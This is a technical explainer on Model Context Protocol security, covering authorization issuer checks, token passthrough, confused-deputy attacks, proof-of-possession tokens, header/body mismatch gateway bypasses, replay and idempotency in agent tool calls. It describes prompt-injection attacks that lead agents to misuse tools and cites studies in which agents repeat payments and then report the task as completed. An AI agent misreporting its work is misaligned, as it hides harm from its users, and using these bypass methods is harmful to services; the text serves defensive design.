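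The attacker can't avoid the check by putting `https://honest.example` in its own metadata. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject metadata whose issuer differs from the one it used to find that metadata. The client must also compare issuers character by character, so an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch.

Not every authorization server sends its issuer yet, so the client's action depends on what the metadata advertises:

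| Metadata advertises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues |

The last row leaves a gap, because a client gets no protection when an honest authorization server omits `iss`. MCP is stricter about PKCE, where the process ends if support is missing. In the proposal behind this rule, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, Lauber (2026) attributes the compromise to the number of authorization servers that don't send `iss`. The maintainers expect to make it mandatory in a later revision. This will change nothing for some operators. In *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, DeCock writes that Duende IdentityServer, which DeCock's own company makes, already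 sends the parameter by default.

Another OAuth defence is for the client to use a different redirect address for each authorization server. Lauber rejected it for MCP because a Client ID Metadata Document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server the client might connect to.

### Credentials kept separate for each issuer

A client may also have its own credentials, such as an identifier and a secret, that it uses to prove its identity to an authorization server. If an MCP server changes its metadata to point to a new authorization server, a poorly written client might send the new server the secret it used with the old one. A malicious server could exploit this to collect secrets.

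SEP-2352, a proposal that is now part of the July revision, closes this route. Clients must store credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them and must never use them with another server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* requires the client to register again when the authorization server changes. If a developer arranged the credentials in advance, the client should show an error instead. Identifiers based on metadata documents are exempt, since they are public web addresses and work anywhere.

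Automated clients that have no user to ask need the same care. In the official code samples described in Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials*, the developer sets the expected issuer in advance, and the client does not send its credentials to any other authorization server that an MCP server advertises.

### Why servers must not pass tokens on

Many MCP servers fetch their data from another company's service. For example, a calendar server might call an office suite's API. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the client's token to that service, a practice known as "token passthrough", although this would be the simplest design.

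Forwarding a token defeats the audience check, because it works only if one of the two services accepts a token meant for the other. The office suite's logs may also attribute a request to the client when the calendar server sent it, and the calendar server may be unable to tell its clients apart. If the calendar server doesn't check the tokens it forwards, a thief with a stolen token can use the server as a relay to extract data. Rate limits may also fail if they depend on knowing who is calling.

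The calendar server must instead act as an OAuth client and get a separate token from the office suite's authorization server. Each token then has one audience, and each service can apply its own limits.

Separate tokens don't solve everything. A server that holds its own access to another service can become a confused deputy, a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority for them. Model Context Protocol describes a case that requires four conditions:

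- The MCP server uses one fixed identifier at the other service, whichever client it is acting for.
- It lets new clients register themselves.
- The other service's authorization server remembers the user's approval in a browser cookie.
- The MCP server doesn't ask the user to approve each client separately.

The office suite treats all clients of the calendar server as one application, so a user who has approved one client has in effect approved them all. If an attacker registers a client and gets the user to open a link, the office suite finds the cookie from the earlier approval and skips its approval page. The calendar server then sends an authorization code to the attacker's client, which gives the attacker access to the user's account.

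To prevent this, the MCP server must get the user's approval itself before it involves the other service. Its approval page must name the client, list the permissions and show where the authorization code will go. The server must store approvals separately for each user and client. It must also check that the client's redirect address exactly matches the registered one, without allowing wildcards. Users see one more page for each new client, which seems a small inconvenience given that it closes off a way to take over accounts.

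### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

MCP's standard access token is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. If a token leaks through a log file or a compromised gateway, anyone who obtains it can use it at the server it was meant for until it expires, so authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens. Clients that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop applications, get a new refresh token (used to obtain new access tokens) each time they use the old one.

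Proof-of-possession tokens make theft less useful. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines the version that MCP's maintainers want to adopt. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends the token and a proof signed with its private key. The proof contains the request's HTTP method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server receiving the request checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one tied to the token.

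| | Bearer token | DPoP token |
|---|---|---|
| What the client needs | The token | The token and a private key |
| A thief copies only the token | Can use it until it expires | Can't create valid proofs |
| A thief copies the token and the key | Can use it until it expires | Can use it until it expires |
| A gateway changes the request body | The token remains valid | The token and the proof remain valid |

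DPoP doesn't sign the body of the request, so it complements TLS and message signatures but can't replace either. The client also has to protect a key and sign a proof for each request, and the server has to check one more signature.

MCP hasn't adopted DPoP yet. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* listed a DPoP proposal as under review but outside the maintainers' priorities. By August, the *MCP Roadmap* listed it as a priority. The November update still lists finalising the specification as future work and assigns it to a working group on agent identity that is still forming (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The current authorization specification requires bearer tokens, and the two official extensions cover automated clients and centrally managed company access.

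The same roadmap describes a wider problem, which is that OAuth in MCP relies on a person with a browser to approve access. Agents increasingly run in the cloud while the user is away, or pass work on to other agents that should have fewer permissions. Many existing servers handle these cases with pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which are especially attractive to thieves.

### A valid token for an unwanted call

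When a token has the right audience and issuer and the client holds the matching key, the server can verify that the client may call the tool, but not that the user wanted this call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares several kinds of credential and finds that even proof-of-possession tokens don't prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. In the GitHub case, the agent read private repositories using access that the user really had.

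Scopes narrow the possibilities, but a scope such as `files:write` covers many files and every occasion until the token expires. MCP lets clients start with few scopes and ask for more when a call needs them. If a token lacks a scope, the server refuses the call and lists what is missing. The client then requests

new scopes = scopes requested earlier ∪ scopes the server now asks for.

The union keeps the client from losing permissions it still needs, but an agent's token tends to accumulate permissions during a long task. Each extension may also interrupt the user. Model Context Protocol advises servers to ask for everything an operation needs at once and recommends including related scopes to reduce interruptions, though these broader permissions make a stolen token more useful to an attacker.

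Several proposals add a decision about each call. The simplest puts a policy service behind the gateway. In *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a co-founder of Permit.io, which sells such a service, suggests checking the user, tool, arguments and circumstances before every sensitive call. Reading a support ticket might pass automatically, while issuing a refund might need a person's approval. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) also proposes that fixed rules decide before an action runs, and argues that the gap between what agents can do and what they should do is a problem of authorization, not alignment. This is persuasive for a spending limit, which software can check exactly, but less so for an email, because no rule about recipients and sizes can determine whether the user wanted it sent.

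*aiAuthZ* (2026) ties each tool call more closely to a user. Each user has a secret key and authenticates every message to the agent with an HMAC. The software running the agent must attach the identifier of a verified message to each tool call, so it can't act for another user just by naming them. A separate gateway checks the call against the user's role and retrieves the necessary credentials only after allowing it. Existing MCP clients can connect to the gateway as they would to an ordinary server, but an organisation has to issue a key to every user and adapt the software that runs its agents.

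*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that derives an "intent certificate" from the user's request, hides tools the request doesn't call for, and checks every proposed call and its contents against the certificate. The certificate can reduce the agent's existing permissions but not add to them. If the user asks whether to take a coat in New York, the certificate could allow `get_weather` and exclude the email tool, so hostile text in the weather report couldn't get the agent to use that tool.

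A request such as "deal with the open issues" is harder, because a narrow certificate may block steps that the user would have welcomed and a broad one may allow the harmful call. Agents finish fewer tasks if they have to ask the user in doubtful cases, as Maloyan and Namiot found with approvals for flows between servers. Fixed policies avoid most of these questions, but someone has to write and update them as tools change, and every call has to wait for one more service to answer.

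## Requests whose headers and body disagree

A gateway or policy service can evaluate a tool call only if it can identify the tool. Before July 2026, only the JSON body identified the tool. Every MCP operation, from listing tools to transferring money, reached a remote server as a POST to the same web address. To treat these operations differently, a gateway had to parse every body, and many load balancers and rate limiters can't parse JSON-RPC.

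### Why the headers repeat the body

The July revision copies the important fields into HTTP headers, as proposed in SEP-2243, Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026).

| Header | Copied from | Used on |
|---|---|---|
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The version in the `_meta` field | Every request |
| `Mcp-Method` | The method, such as `tools/call` | Every request |
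| `Mcp-Name` | The name of the tool or prompt, or the address of the resource | Requests that call a tool, fetch a prompt or read a resource |
| `Mcp-Param-…` | An argument that the server has marked | Calls that include the argument |

*A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a rule that limits each customer to ten calls a minute to a database tool and bars test machines from using the tool in a particular region. Engineers often declined to write such rules because enforcing them meant reading an argument deep inside the request body. A rate limiter can now count requests by two headers instead.

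TLS encrypts HTTP headers along with the body, so the gateway still has to terminate the TLS connection to read them, but it doesn't have to parse the body.

The proposal's designers also considered putting the method and tool name in the URL. That would have required a major update to existing servers and perhaps two sets of URLs, whereas all widely used load balancers can already route by header.

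### When the gateway reads one copy and the server obeys the other

The client writes both the headers and the body, and nothing in HTTP makes them agree. *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* (Posta, 2026) describes a company that lets a support agent use one harmless tool on a server. The same server has another tool that prints its environment variables, which often include passwords. If the gateway checks only `Mcp-Name`, a request can name the harmless tool in the header and the other tool in the body. The gateway lets the request through, and a server that reads only the body returns its environment variables. A client could also put a false region or customer name in a header to reach a less secure data centre or avoid a rate limit.

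Websites have long been vulnerable to a related attack called HTTP request smuggling. A front-end server and the server behind it disagree about where one request ends and the next begins, so an attacker can hide a second request inside the first. In MCP, the gateway and server agree on where the request ends but not on what it requests. In both cases, one program makes the security decision and another acts on a different reading of the same message.

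The cloud security company Akamai raised this risk in June 2026, while the revision was still a release candidate. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri call it "protocol confusion" and warn that it could let attackers bypass security controls or evade monitoring. They also warn about secrets copied into headers and about unsigned metadata that servers mistake for proof of identity. The article ends by promoting Akamai's products for protecting MCP traffic, but the specification itself addresses the same problems.

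Posta, who writes for a gateway project, lists a prompt-injected agent among the possible attackers. This attack is less likely than it sounds because a correctly written client builds the headers from the body. Prompt injection can cause a harmful call, but the call's headers will still match its body. To create a mismatch, the agent would have to write its own HTTP requests, for instance through a command line. A modified client with valid credentials is a more obvious threat.

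A gateway that reads the body can also be unsafe. GitLab records a flaw in Envoy AI Gateway, which accepted field names with the wrong capitalisation, whereas MCP software that follows the standard ignores such fields. The gateway also altered messages as it forwarded them, which allowed unwanted requests to reach the server.

### The validation rule

Model Context Protocol uses a database tool, `execute_sql`, to show how the copies should look. When the client asks for a query to run in the region `us-west1`, each header has a counterpart in the body:

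| Field in the body | Header that must match it | Value in both |
|---|---|---|
| `region`, among the arguments | `Mcp-Param-Region` | `us-west1` |
| `name`, among the parameters | `Mcp-Name` | `execute_sql` |
| `method` | `Mcp-Method` | `tools/call` |
| The protocol version, in `_meta` | `MCP-Protocol-Version` | `2026-07-28` |

The body also contains the query itself, which has no header.

Any server that processes the body must compare the two copies:

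1. It checks that the required headers are present and contain only valid characters.
2. It decodes any value that the client has encoded.
3. It compares each header with the matching field in the body. Capitalisation matters in the values but not in the header names. The server should compare integers as numbers, so that `42.0` equals `42`.
4. If a header is missing or a value differs, it rejects the request with HTTP status 400 and the JSON-RPC error `HeaderMismatch`, code -32020.

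In the specification's example of an error, the tool name is `foo` in the header and `bar` in the body. The server doesn't determine which name is correct.

Decoding is necessary because HTTP headers can reliably carry only basic Latin letters, digits, punctuation, spaces and tabs. The client converts any other value to Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with a small set of safe characters, and puts it between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. The encoding also prevents header injection, in which a line break inside a value makes the receiver treat the text after it as another header. Gateways must decode these values too. Körbächer points out that a rule for a region called "São Paulo" would otherwise silently fail to match.

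SEP-2243 originally gave `HeaderMismatch` the error code -32001, but the maintainers changed it before the final release. According to Körbächer, parts of the proposal and the documentation for the official C# development kit still show the old code.

A mismatch can also be accidental. If a server starts requiring a new header while the client still has an old tool definition, the call fails. The client should then fetch the tool list again and retry with the right headers.

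The official TypeScript development kit performs these checks and rejects mismatches, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. But developers have to turn on support for the July revision themselves.

### What a gateway can decide from headers alone

Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* distinguishes between refusing a request and allowing one. Tigera sells a gateway, but its reasoning is easy to check:

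| | Header and body match | Header and body differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway refuses the call | Applies the policy correctly | Refuses a call that the server should have rejected anyway |
| Gateway allows the call | Applies the policy correctly | Relies on the server to reject the call |

When a header names a forbidden tool, a gateway can refuse the call without reading the body. A gateway that allows a sensitive call based on the header alone depends on the server behind it to check that the header matches the body. Servers that use older versions of the protocol don't have to do this, so a gateway that relies on these headers should also check the protocol version.

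Tigera and Posta both recommend that gateways read the body before allowing sensitive calls. This is slower than relying on the headers, but it delays only calls where a mistake would be harmful. Gateways can still use the headers to route and rate-limit calls to harmless tools.

Gateways need access to the body for some tasks. If a user is allowed to call only two of a server's 100 tools, a gateway that reads only headers can't remove the other 98 from the server's tool list. The model then receives tools it can't use and may keep calling them. A gateway that combines several servers under one address also has to change tool names in the body so that no two tools have the same name.

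### Arguments that servers copy into headers

A server chooses which arguments to copy into headers by adding `x-mcp-header` to the tool's input schema. In the database example, the `region` argument has the annotation `"x-mcp-header": "Region"`, so the client sends its value as `Mcp-Param-Region`. Because the `Mcp-Param-` prefix is fixed, a server can't use an annotation to replace a standard header such as `Mcp-Method`.

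The annotation has to meet several conditions:

- **The name must be a valid header name.** It can't be empty or contain spaces, colons or line breaks.
- **No two arguments may share a name.** Differences in capitalisation don't count, since HTTP ignores them in header names.
- **The argument must be a string, an integer or a boolean.** Integers must lie between −(2⁵³ − 1) and 2⁵³ − 1. Outside that range, JavaScript can store two different integers as the same number, so a comparison could miss a difference.
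- **The argument must have a fixed place in the schema.** It may be inside an object, but not inside a list or a part of the schema that applies only under certain conditions.

If an annotation breaks any of these rules, a client using Streamable HTTP must leave the whole tool out of its list. If the client ignored only the annotation, it could send calls without a header that the server or gateway expects. The client should also log a warning with the tool's name and the reason for leaving it out. The server's other tools remain available. Clients using stdio may ignore these annotations.

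Akamai warns that a developer might mark an argument that contains a password, an access key or personal data. Every load balancer, proxy and logging system that handles the decrypted request could then read the value. These systems can often read the body too, but many of them routinely log headers and never store bodies. Base64 encoding doesn't protect the value, since anyone can decode it.

Model Context Protocol advises server developers not to mark sensitive arguments, but it requires clients to copy every marked argument into a header. Clients also can't reliably predict what an argument will contain. If a weather server marked `location`, most calls would put a city in the header, but some might put a home address there. Körbächer recommends that companies review every `x-mcp-header` annotation before they use a server, which seems a sensible addition to reviewing its tool descriptions.

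Long values can also cause requests to fail, because the proposal sets no size limit for headers, while web servers and networks impose their own limits, from about 4 to 128 kilobytes. The TypeScript kit doesn't copy arguments into headers when it runs in a web page, because browser security rules require a list of permitted header names in advance. A server that follows the validation rule would have to reject a call from such a client if it included a marked argument.

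### Metadata is not proof of identity

The `_meta` field carries information about a message, and clients can add their own entries. Akamai warns that a client could use it to claim to be an authenticated administrator. MCP doesn't sign these entries, so a server that accepted the claim could give an attacker another customer's data. Akamai's article presents `_meta` as new, but earlier versions of MCP already had it.

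A server has to use the protocol version and client capabilities in `_meta` to decide how to reply, but they don't determine what the client may do. The specification addresses part of Akamai's concern by warning that names and versions are self-reported, and the rest more generally by requiring servers to implement proper access controls. Model Context Protocol also reserves certain key names for its own use, but this only prevents naming conflicts and doesn't show that an entry is true.

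A server should take the user's identity and permissions from a validated access token. Akamai recommends cryptographic checks on client-supplied metadata and on state such as `requestState`. A message signature would show which key signed a claim to be an administrator, but not whether the claim is true.

According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kuadrant/Mcp-Gateway package* (2026), a request with a particular header could skip the token check in Kuadrant's MCP gateway and choose which server to contact. The only other safeguard was a shared value in a second header, and its default was written into the program's source code. Comparing headers with the body wouldn't have fixed this, because these headers weren't copies of anything in the body.

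### When a harmful request matches

If every server and gateway that reads the body follows the validation rule, they all act on the same method, tool name and marked arguments. This removes one way to bypass a gateway's policy, but it doesn't determine whether the policy should allow the call.

SEP-2243 includes an analytics tool that takes a customer's name, such as `acme-corp`, and copies it into a header. Someone from another company could write `acme-corp` in both the header and the body, and the comparison between them would succeed. The proposal therefore requires a separate check of the name against the authenticated user's permissions. It notes that a language model or a malicious client may have influenced the value.

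The comparison also leaves out arguments that the server hasn't marked. In the database example, it covers the region but not the query, so a request to read one row and a request to delete a table have identical headers. Even if the gateway reads the whole body, it needs a policy that specifies which queries to allow.

Hostile text that misleads the model doesn't create a mismatch either. In the GitHub attack, a client that followed the July revision would have sent matching headers with each request to read a private repository, so GitHub's server would not have returned a `HeaderMismatch` error.

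## Replayed messages and repeated actions

A request with a valid token, a valid signature and matching headers can still do harm if it arrives twice. Both copies of an order to pay $80 would pass those checks, so the payment could be made twice. Network security has good ways to catch an attacker who resends a recorded message, but they don't stop a legitimate agent from requesting the same action again.

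### Nonces, timestamps and acceptance windows

To recognise repeats, a receiver could store the nonce of every message it has ever accepted. That list would grow forever, so senders also include the time, and receivers accept only recent messages. If a message carries the time t and the nonce n, and the receiver's clock shows c, the receiver accepts it only if

|c − t| ≤ W and n ∉ S,

where W is the acceptance window and S is the set of stored nonces. The receiver can delete a nonce once its message would be too old to pass the first test. With a window of five minutes and 100 requests a second, it never has to store more than about 60,000 nonces. A longer window tolerates slow delivery and inaccurate clocks but needs more storage. The sender has to authenticate the time and the nonce along with the rest of the message, because an attacker could otherwise replace them. MCPS, AttestMCP and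 DPoP proofs all use some version of this scheme.

If a server runs as many copies, they all need access to the same set S. Otherwise, each copy could accept the same message once. Under the July revision, operators can't rely on the same copy receiving both a message and its replay.

Nonces also help keep short requests private. *AEX* includes a hash of each request in its signed records, and someone who sees the hash of a short request could find the request by hashing likely guesses. A random nonce in the request makes this impractical.

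An attacker can also replay a tool's result to the agent, for example an old approval that no longer holds. *TRAP* (2026) found that telling the model about a revoked authorization reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. Two checks in the gateway prevented wrong outcomes in all the tested scenarios. One ties each result to the call that produced it, and the other attaches a single-use ticket to each result. A weaker rule that compared only the object of an action failed when the replayed result concerned the same object.

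### What TLS 1.3 stops, and its early-data exception

An ordinary TLS 1.3 connection blocks replay without clocks or stored nonces, because the server contributes a new random value to each handshake. The exception is early data, which lets a client encrypt its first request with a key saved from an earlier connection and send it with its opening message. That key includes no new random value from the server, so an attacker can record both and send them again, perhaps to another copy of the server.

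The TLS 1.3 standard describes three defences. A server can accept each saved key only once, keep a record of recent opening messages, or reject an opening message that arrives too late. The first two work like nonces and again need a record that all copies of the server share. The third works like an acceptance window.

By default, HTTP allows clients to send only requests with "safe" methods, such as GET, as early data. MCP clients send every remote message as a POST, which isn't a safe method, so a client that follows this rule never sends an MCP request as early data. A server that receives a risky request early can answer with status 425, "Too Early", and the client then resends the request after the handshake.

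### Three ways to act twice

At least three different events can make a server pay the same refund twice, and a nonce check catches only the first:

| Event | What the server receives | Nonce check | What prevents the second refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker resends a recorded message | The same message with the same nonce | Rejects it | The nonce check |
| The client retries because it never got a reply | A new message with a new nonce and the same arguments | Accepts it | An idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry |
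| The model repeats an earlier decision | A new message, perhaps with different wording or a different key | Accepts it | A record of what the user approved and how many times |

Only the first case involves an attacker who copies messages. A nonce check catches those copies, as well as messages that a faulty network delivers twice, because the two look the same to the server. In the other two cases, the sender is entitled to send the message and a correct client gives it a fresh nonce, so the message passes the check.

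### Session identifiers in legacy versions

Session identifiers in legacy versions of MCP had a related weakness, because anyone who presented one could appear to be continuing that session. *MCP-38* lists network sniffing, log files and cross-site scripting as ways to steal an identifier, and notes that some servers generated ones that were easy to guess.

MCP's security guidance described two ways to misuse a stolen session identifier. In the first, the attacker presents it to the server, which treats the attacker as the user. The second works when several copies of a server share a message queue for each session. The attacker sends content to one copy under the victim's identifier, and another copy takes it from the queue and delivers it to the victim's client. The attacker's text may then enter the model's context as if the server had written it.

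*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, by Li, Cai and colleagues (September 2026), turned this description into a formal model. A language model drafted an outline of the protocol, people reviewed it, and software translated it into input for Tamarin. Tamarin found both attacks and a counterexample to the claim that the server accepts only requests from authorised senders. The counterexample arises because the modelled server checks only that the identifier matches its stored copy.

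This result confirms that the published attacks follow from the published description, but it doesn't show how many real servers were vulnerable. The claim was bound to fail because the model has no step that authorises the sender. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues found that their generated models matched expert-written ones least well on verification checks, which matter most here.

A legacy server can avoid the problem by validating the access token on every request and tying each session to one user. MCP's guidance prohibited servers from using sessions for authentication.

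Modern versions have no protocol sessions to hijack, but the explicit identifiers that replaced them, such as `basket_id` in a Model Context Protocol example, need similar care. They often appear in the model's context, where text from other tools could lead the model to disclose them. A server should therefore use a basket identifier only to find the basket, and check that the basket belongs to the user identified by the access token.

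### When the response stream breaks

In legacy versions, a server could number the events in a response stream, so a client that lost its connection could reconnect, name the last event it had received and get the rest. The July revision removed this feature. If the stream breaks, the reply is lost, and the client must send a new request with a new identifier, according to Model Context Protocol.

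Under the Model Context Protocol, the server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work "as soon as practical", but it may already have sent the money by then. The client can't detect whether it did. If the client sends another request, the server can't determine whether it is a retry or a second order, because the request has a new JSON-RPC identifier and nothing in the core protocol links it to the first. The tool itself therefore has to prevent a duplicate payment.

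### A refund that needs confirmation

Some calls deliberately take more than one request. Before July 2026, a server that needed the user's approval could send the client a request and wait. Now it has to return early and let the client call again. The Model Context Protocol specification describes this pattern in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*.

Suppose a support agent can issue refunds through a tool called `issue_refund`, and the company wants a person to confirm each one:

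1. The client calls `issue_refund` for order 1042 and $80. The request has the identifier 1.
2. The server returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains a question for the user and a `requestState`. Request 1 is now over, and the server doesn't have to remember it.
3. The host shows the question to the user, who agrees.
4. The client repeats the original call with the identifier 2, the same arguments, the user's answer and an exact copy of the `requestState`.
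5. The server checks the `requestState`, pays the refund and returns the final result.

Any copy of the server can handle the second call, even if the copy that handled the first call has shut down. The user can also take several minutes to answer without keeping a connection open.

A server may ask the user a question only if the client has declared support for this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that the specification leaves open whether the server should proceed or refuse if the client hasn't declared it. For a refund, refusing is safer.

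### The four recommended checks

In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) compares `requestState` to a continuation token. The server records how to resume an operation, sends that record to a client it can't trust, and relies on the client to return it. Clients must not read or change the record, but a dishonest client could mark a refund as already confirmed or substitute another order. The specification therefore instructs servers to treat it as attacker-controlled input.

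For the refund, the state might contain the following before the server seals it:

```json
{
  "user": "dana",
  "expires": "14:10",
  "request": "tools/call issue_refund",
  "arguments_hash": "9f2c...",
  "step": "waiting for confirmation"
}
```

The server computes an authentication code over these fields with a secret key, or encrypts them in a way that also reveals tampering. The specification requires this protection whenever the state affects permissions, access to data or business decisions. It recommends including the user, an expiry time and the original request, so that the server can make four checks on the second call:

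| Check | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Integrity: the authentication code is correct | State in which someone has changed the step or any other field |
| User: the access token belongs to Dana | State that another user has copied from a log |
| Expiry: it is not yet 14:10 | A confirmation that arrives the next day |
| Matching request: the method, tool and arguments are the same | State for order 1042 attached to a call about order 2077 |

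None of these checks covers the user's answer, which the client puts in a separate field. The server has to rely on the host to ask a person. *When Neither Side Confirms* notes that a confirmation from the model itself doesn't count, because hostile text could have caused the model to give it.

### Why the server must enforce single use

Suppose the server pays the $80 at 14:03, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The client sends the call again with the identifier 3 and the same `requestState`. The state is intact, the user is still Dana, it is before 14:10, and the order and amount match. All four checks pass, so the server pays another $80.

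According to the specification, the checks shorten the period in which someone can reuse the state, but don't guarantee that the server uses it only once. They can't guarantee this because the state looks the same before and after the refund. The server has to record the payment in a place that all its copies can read.

Körbächer recommends adding a nonce or redemption identifier to the state, for example `"refund_id": "r-7731"`. The server records this identifier in a database that rejects duplicates. If the identifier is already there, the server returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The server must then store some state again, but only for operations that need this check, so a server that only reads data can skip it.

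The timing of the entry also matters. If the server records the refund as done and crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing. If it pays first and crashes before recording the refund, the customer may get two refunds. To avoid both problems, the server can record that it has started the refund, pay, and then record that it has finished. After a crash, it checks with the payment provider about every refund recorded as started but not finished.

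Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested such a design by crashing an agent's software and causing other faults. In 200 known cases of crashes and replays, the full design never repeated an action, while each of three simpler designs did so 117 times. In another test, Xu disabled only the step that checks the target system to find out what happened. The software still repeated no actions, but after all 100 known crashes that followed an action, it couldn't determine whether it had acted. The tests used one machine and a simulated target.

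In this implementation, the full design handled about one-seventh as many actions as a version that skipped the safety checks. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so faults in saving records left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

### How the official libraries protect `requestState`

The official Python and TypeScript development kits have different defaults.

In Python, the standard `MCPServer` class encrypts and authenticates every `requestState` without any configuration. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that the class also ties the state to the user, the tool and its arguments, and the exact question the user saw. If a developer later changes the question, the server asks again instead of accepting the old answer. Every failed check produces the same error message, so an attacker can't learn which check failed.

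In TypeScript, protection is optional, and developers who want it have to supply a verification function. Model Context Protocol provides a helper that creates one. Without a verification function, the tool's code receives whatever the client sent.

| | Python `MCPServer` | Python low-level `Server` | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected by default | Yes | No | No |
| What the developer has to do | Nothing, for a server that runs as one process | Add a component | Supply a verification function |
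| Client can read the state | No | Yes, until the developer adds protection | Yes, even with the official helper, which signs but doesn't encrypt |

The Python default is safer because developers who have never thought about tampering still get protection. But each process generates its own key when it starts, so another copy of the server, or the same one after a restart, rejects the state and the user has to start over. Companies that run several copies need to give them all the same key. If a gateway checks access tokens and the Python server never sees them, the server can't check which user the state belongs to unless the developer supplies the user's identity another way.

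The Python source code on Model Context Protocol's *request_state* reference page sets state to expire after 600 seconds by default, and the server also rejects state whose issue time is too far in the future. The code keeps no record of the state it has accepted, so a developer whose tool pays refunds still has to ensure that each state is used only once.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending $80 is not. An idempotency key makes operations like the payment safe to retry. The client creates a random key for each intended action and sends that key with the first request and every retry. The service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action.

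Every message needs a new nonce, so a retry should carry a new one along with the unchanged idempotency key from the original request. The server can then accept the retry as a new message and still recognize that it requests the same action.

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) say a retry is justified if either the service guarantees that reusing the same key can't cause a second effect, or reliable evidence shows that the first attempt ended without causing one. A search that finds nothing isn't enough, because the first attempt may still be running or its effect may not be visible yet.

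Keys also have limits:

- **They expire.** In the service that Liu and colleagues simulated, the guarantee lasts 24 hours. A retry after that could repeat the action.
- **The first attempt must include the key.** Adding one to the retry doesn't help, since the service has nothing to compare it with.
- **The service has to honour them.** *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) adds that a second supplier knows nothing of a key sent to the first. Its design therefore never switches suppliers when the outcome of an action is uncertain.
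- **The model may pick the wrong one.** Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key and an invalid extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the other an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

The last limit is specific to agents. A conventional program reuses the key as its developer programmed it to, but a model's choice of key can depend on a label. The host's software should therefore create the key and attach it to retries.

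MCP has no standard argument for an idempotency key. A server can mark a tool as idempotent, but that annotation is only a hint.

### How often agents repeat actions

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5, that had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through, but the service returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its payments, found the $200 payment and did not resend it. In another, it paid the same person again. The benchmark's test passed both runs because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

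Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured this on a larger scale, running 25,930 episodes in which production agents used MCP to reach simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li introduced faults at chosen moments and counted what the services had actually done.

When the reply was lost after the action had finished, the six strongest models checked before repeating the action and caused duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes. But when the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the same models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

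Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. After a request times out, the service may never carry it out, or may carry it out after a delay δ. Until the effect becomes visible, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must resend the request by some time T. If δ is longer than T plus the time an effect takes to show up, the agent also resends it in the second case, and the action happens twice.

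Waiting before checking helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to the correct outcome in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84%.

Idempotency keys worked better. Li compared four models on services where only a few tools accepted a key with the same models on services where every tool that needed one did:

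| Fault | Duplicates with keys on a few tools | Duplicates with keys on every such tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the action | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading error after the action | 21% | 6% |
| Action completed late | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. When the first request was late, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key.

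Some apparent safeguards made matters worse. Automatically retrying failed requests without telling the model lowered the share of correct outcomes from 72% to 50%. Agents produced fewer duplicates with tools that offered no way to check an action (13%) than with tools that did (28% to 31%), because agents that couldn't check usually asked a person.

These percentages apply only to episodes where something went wrong, so the overall rate in practice depends on how often replies get lost. The instructions also included a sentence requesting that every action happen exactly once. Without it, duplicates from late actions rose from 58% to 71%.

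### When the model makes the decision again

An idempotency key prevents a repeated action only if the software can tell that two calls are attempts at the same action. An agent may make a repeat call that looks new when it plans again after an unclear reply, hands work to another agent or restarts after a crash.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call the result "semantic replay". In their example, a user confirms one transfer of $500, and the system issues a single-use token. The transfer succeeds but the reply is lost, so the agent asks again. The system then issues a second single-use token for the same confirmation, and another $500 leaves the account.

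In 10,152 test runs, agents based on three model families faced uncertain outcomes. They proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was highest after a lost acknowledgement, at 58%, and lowest after a handover or restart, at 24%.
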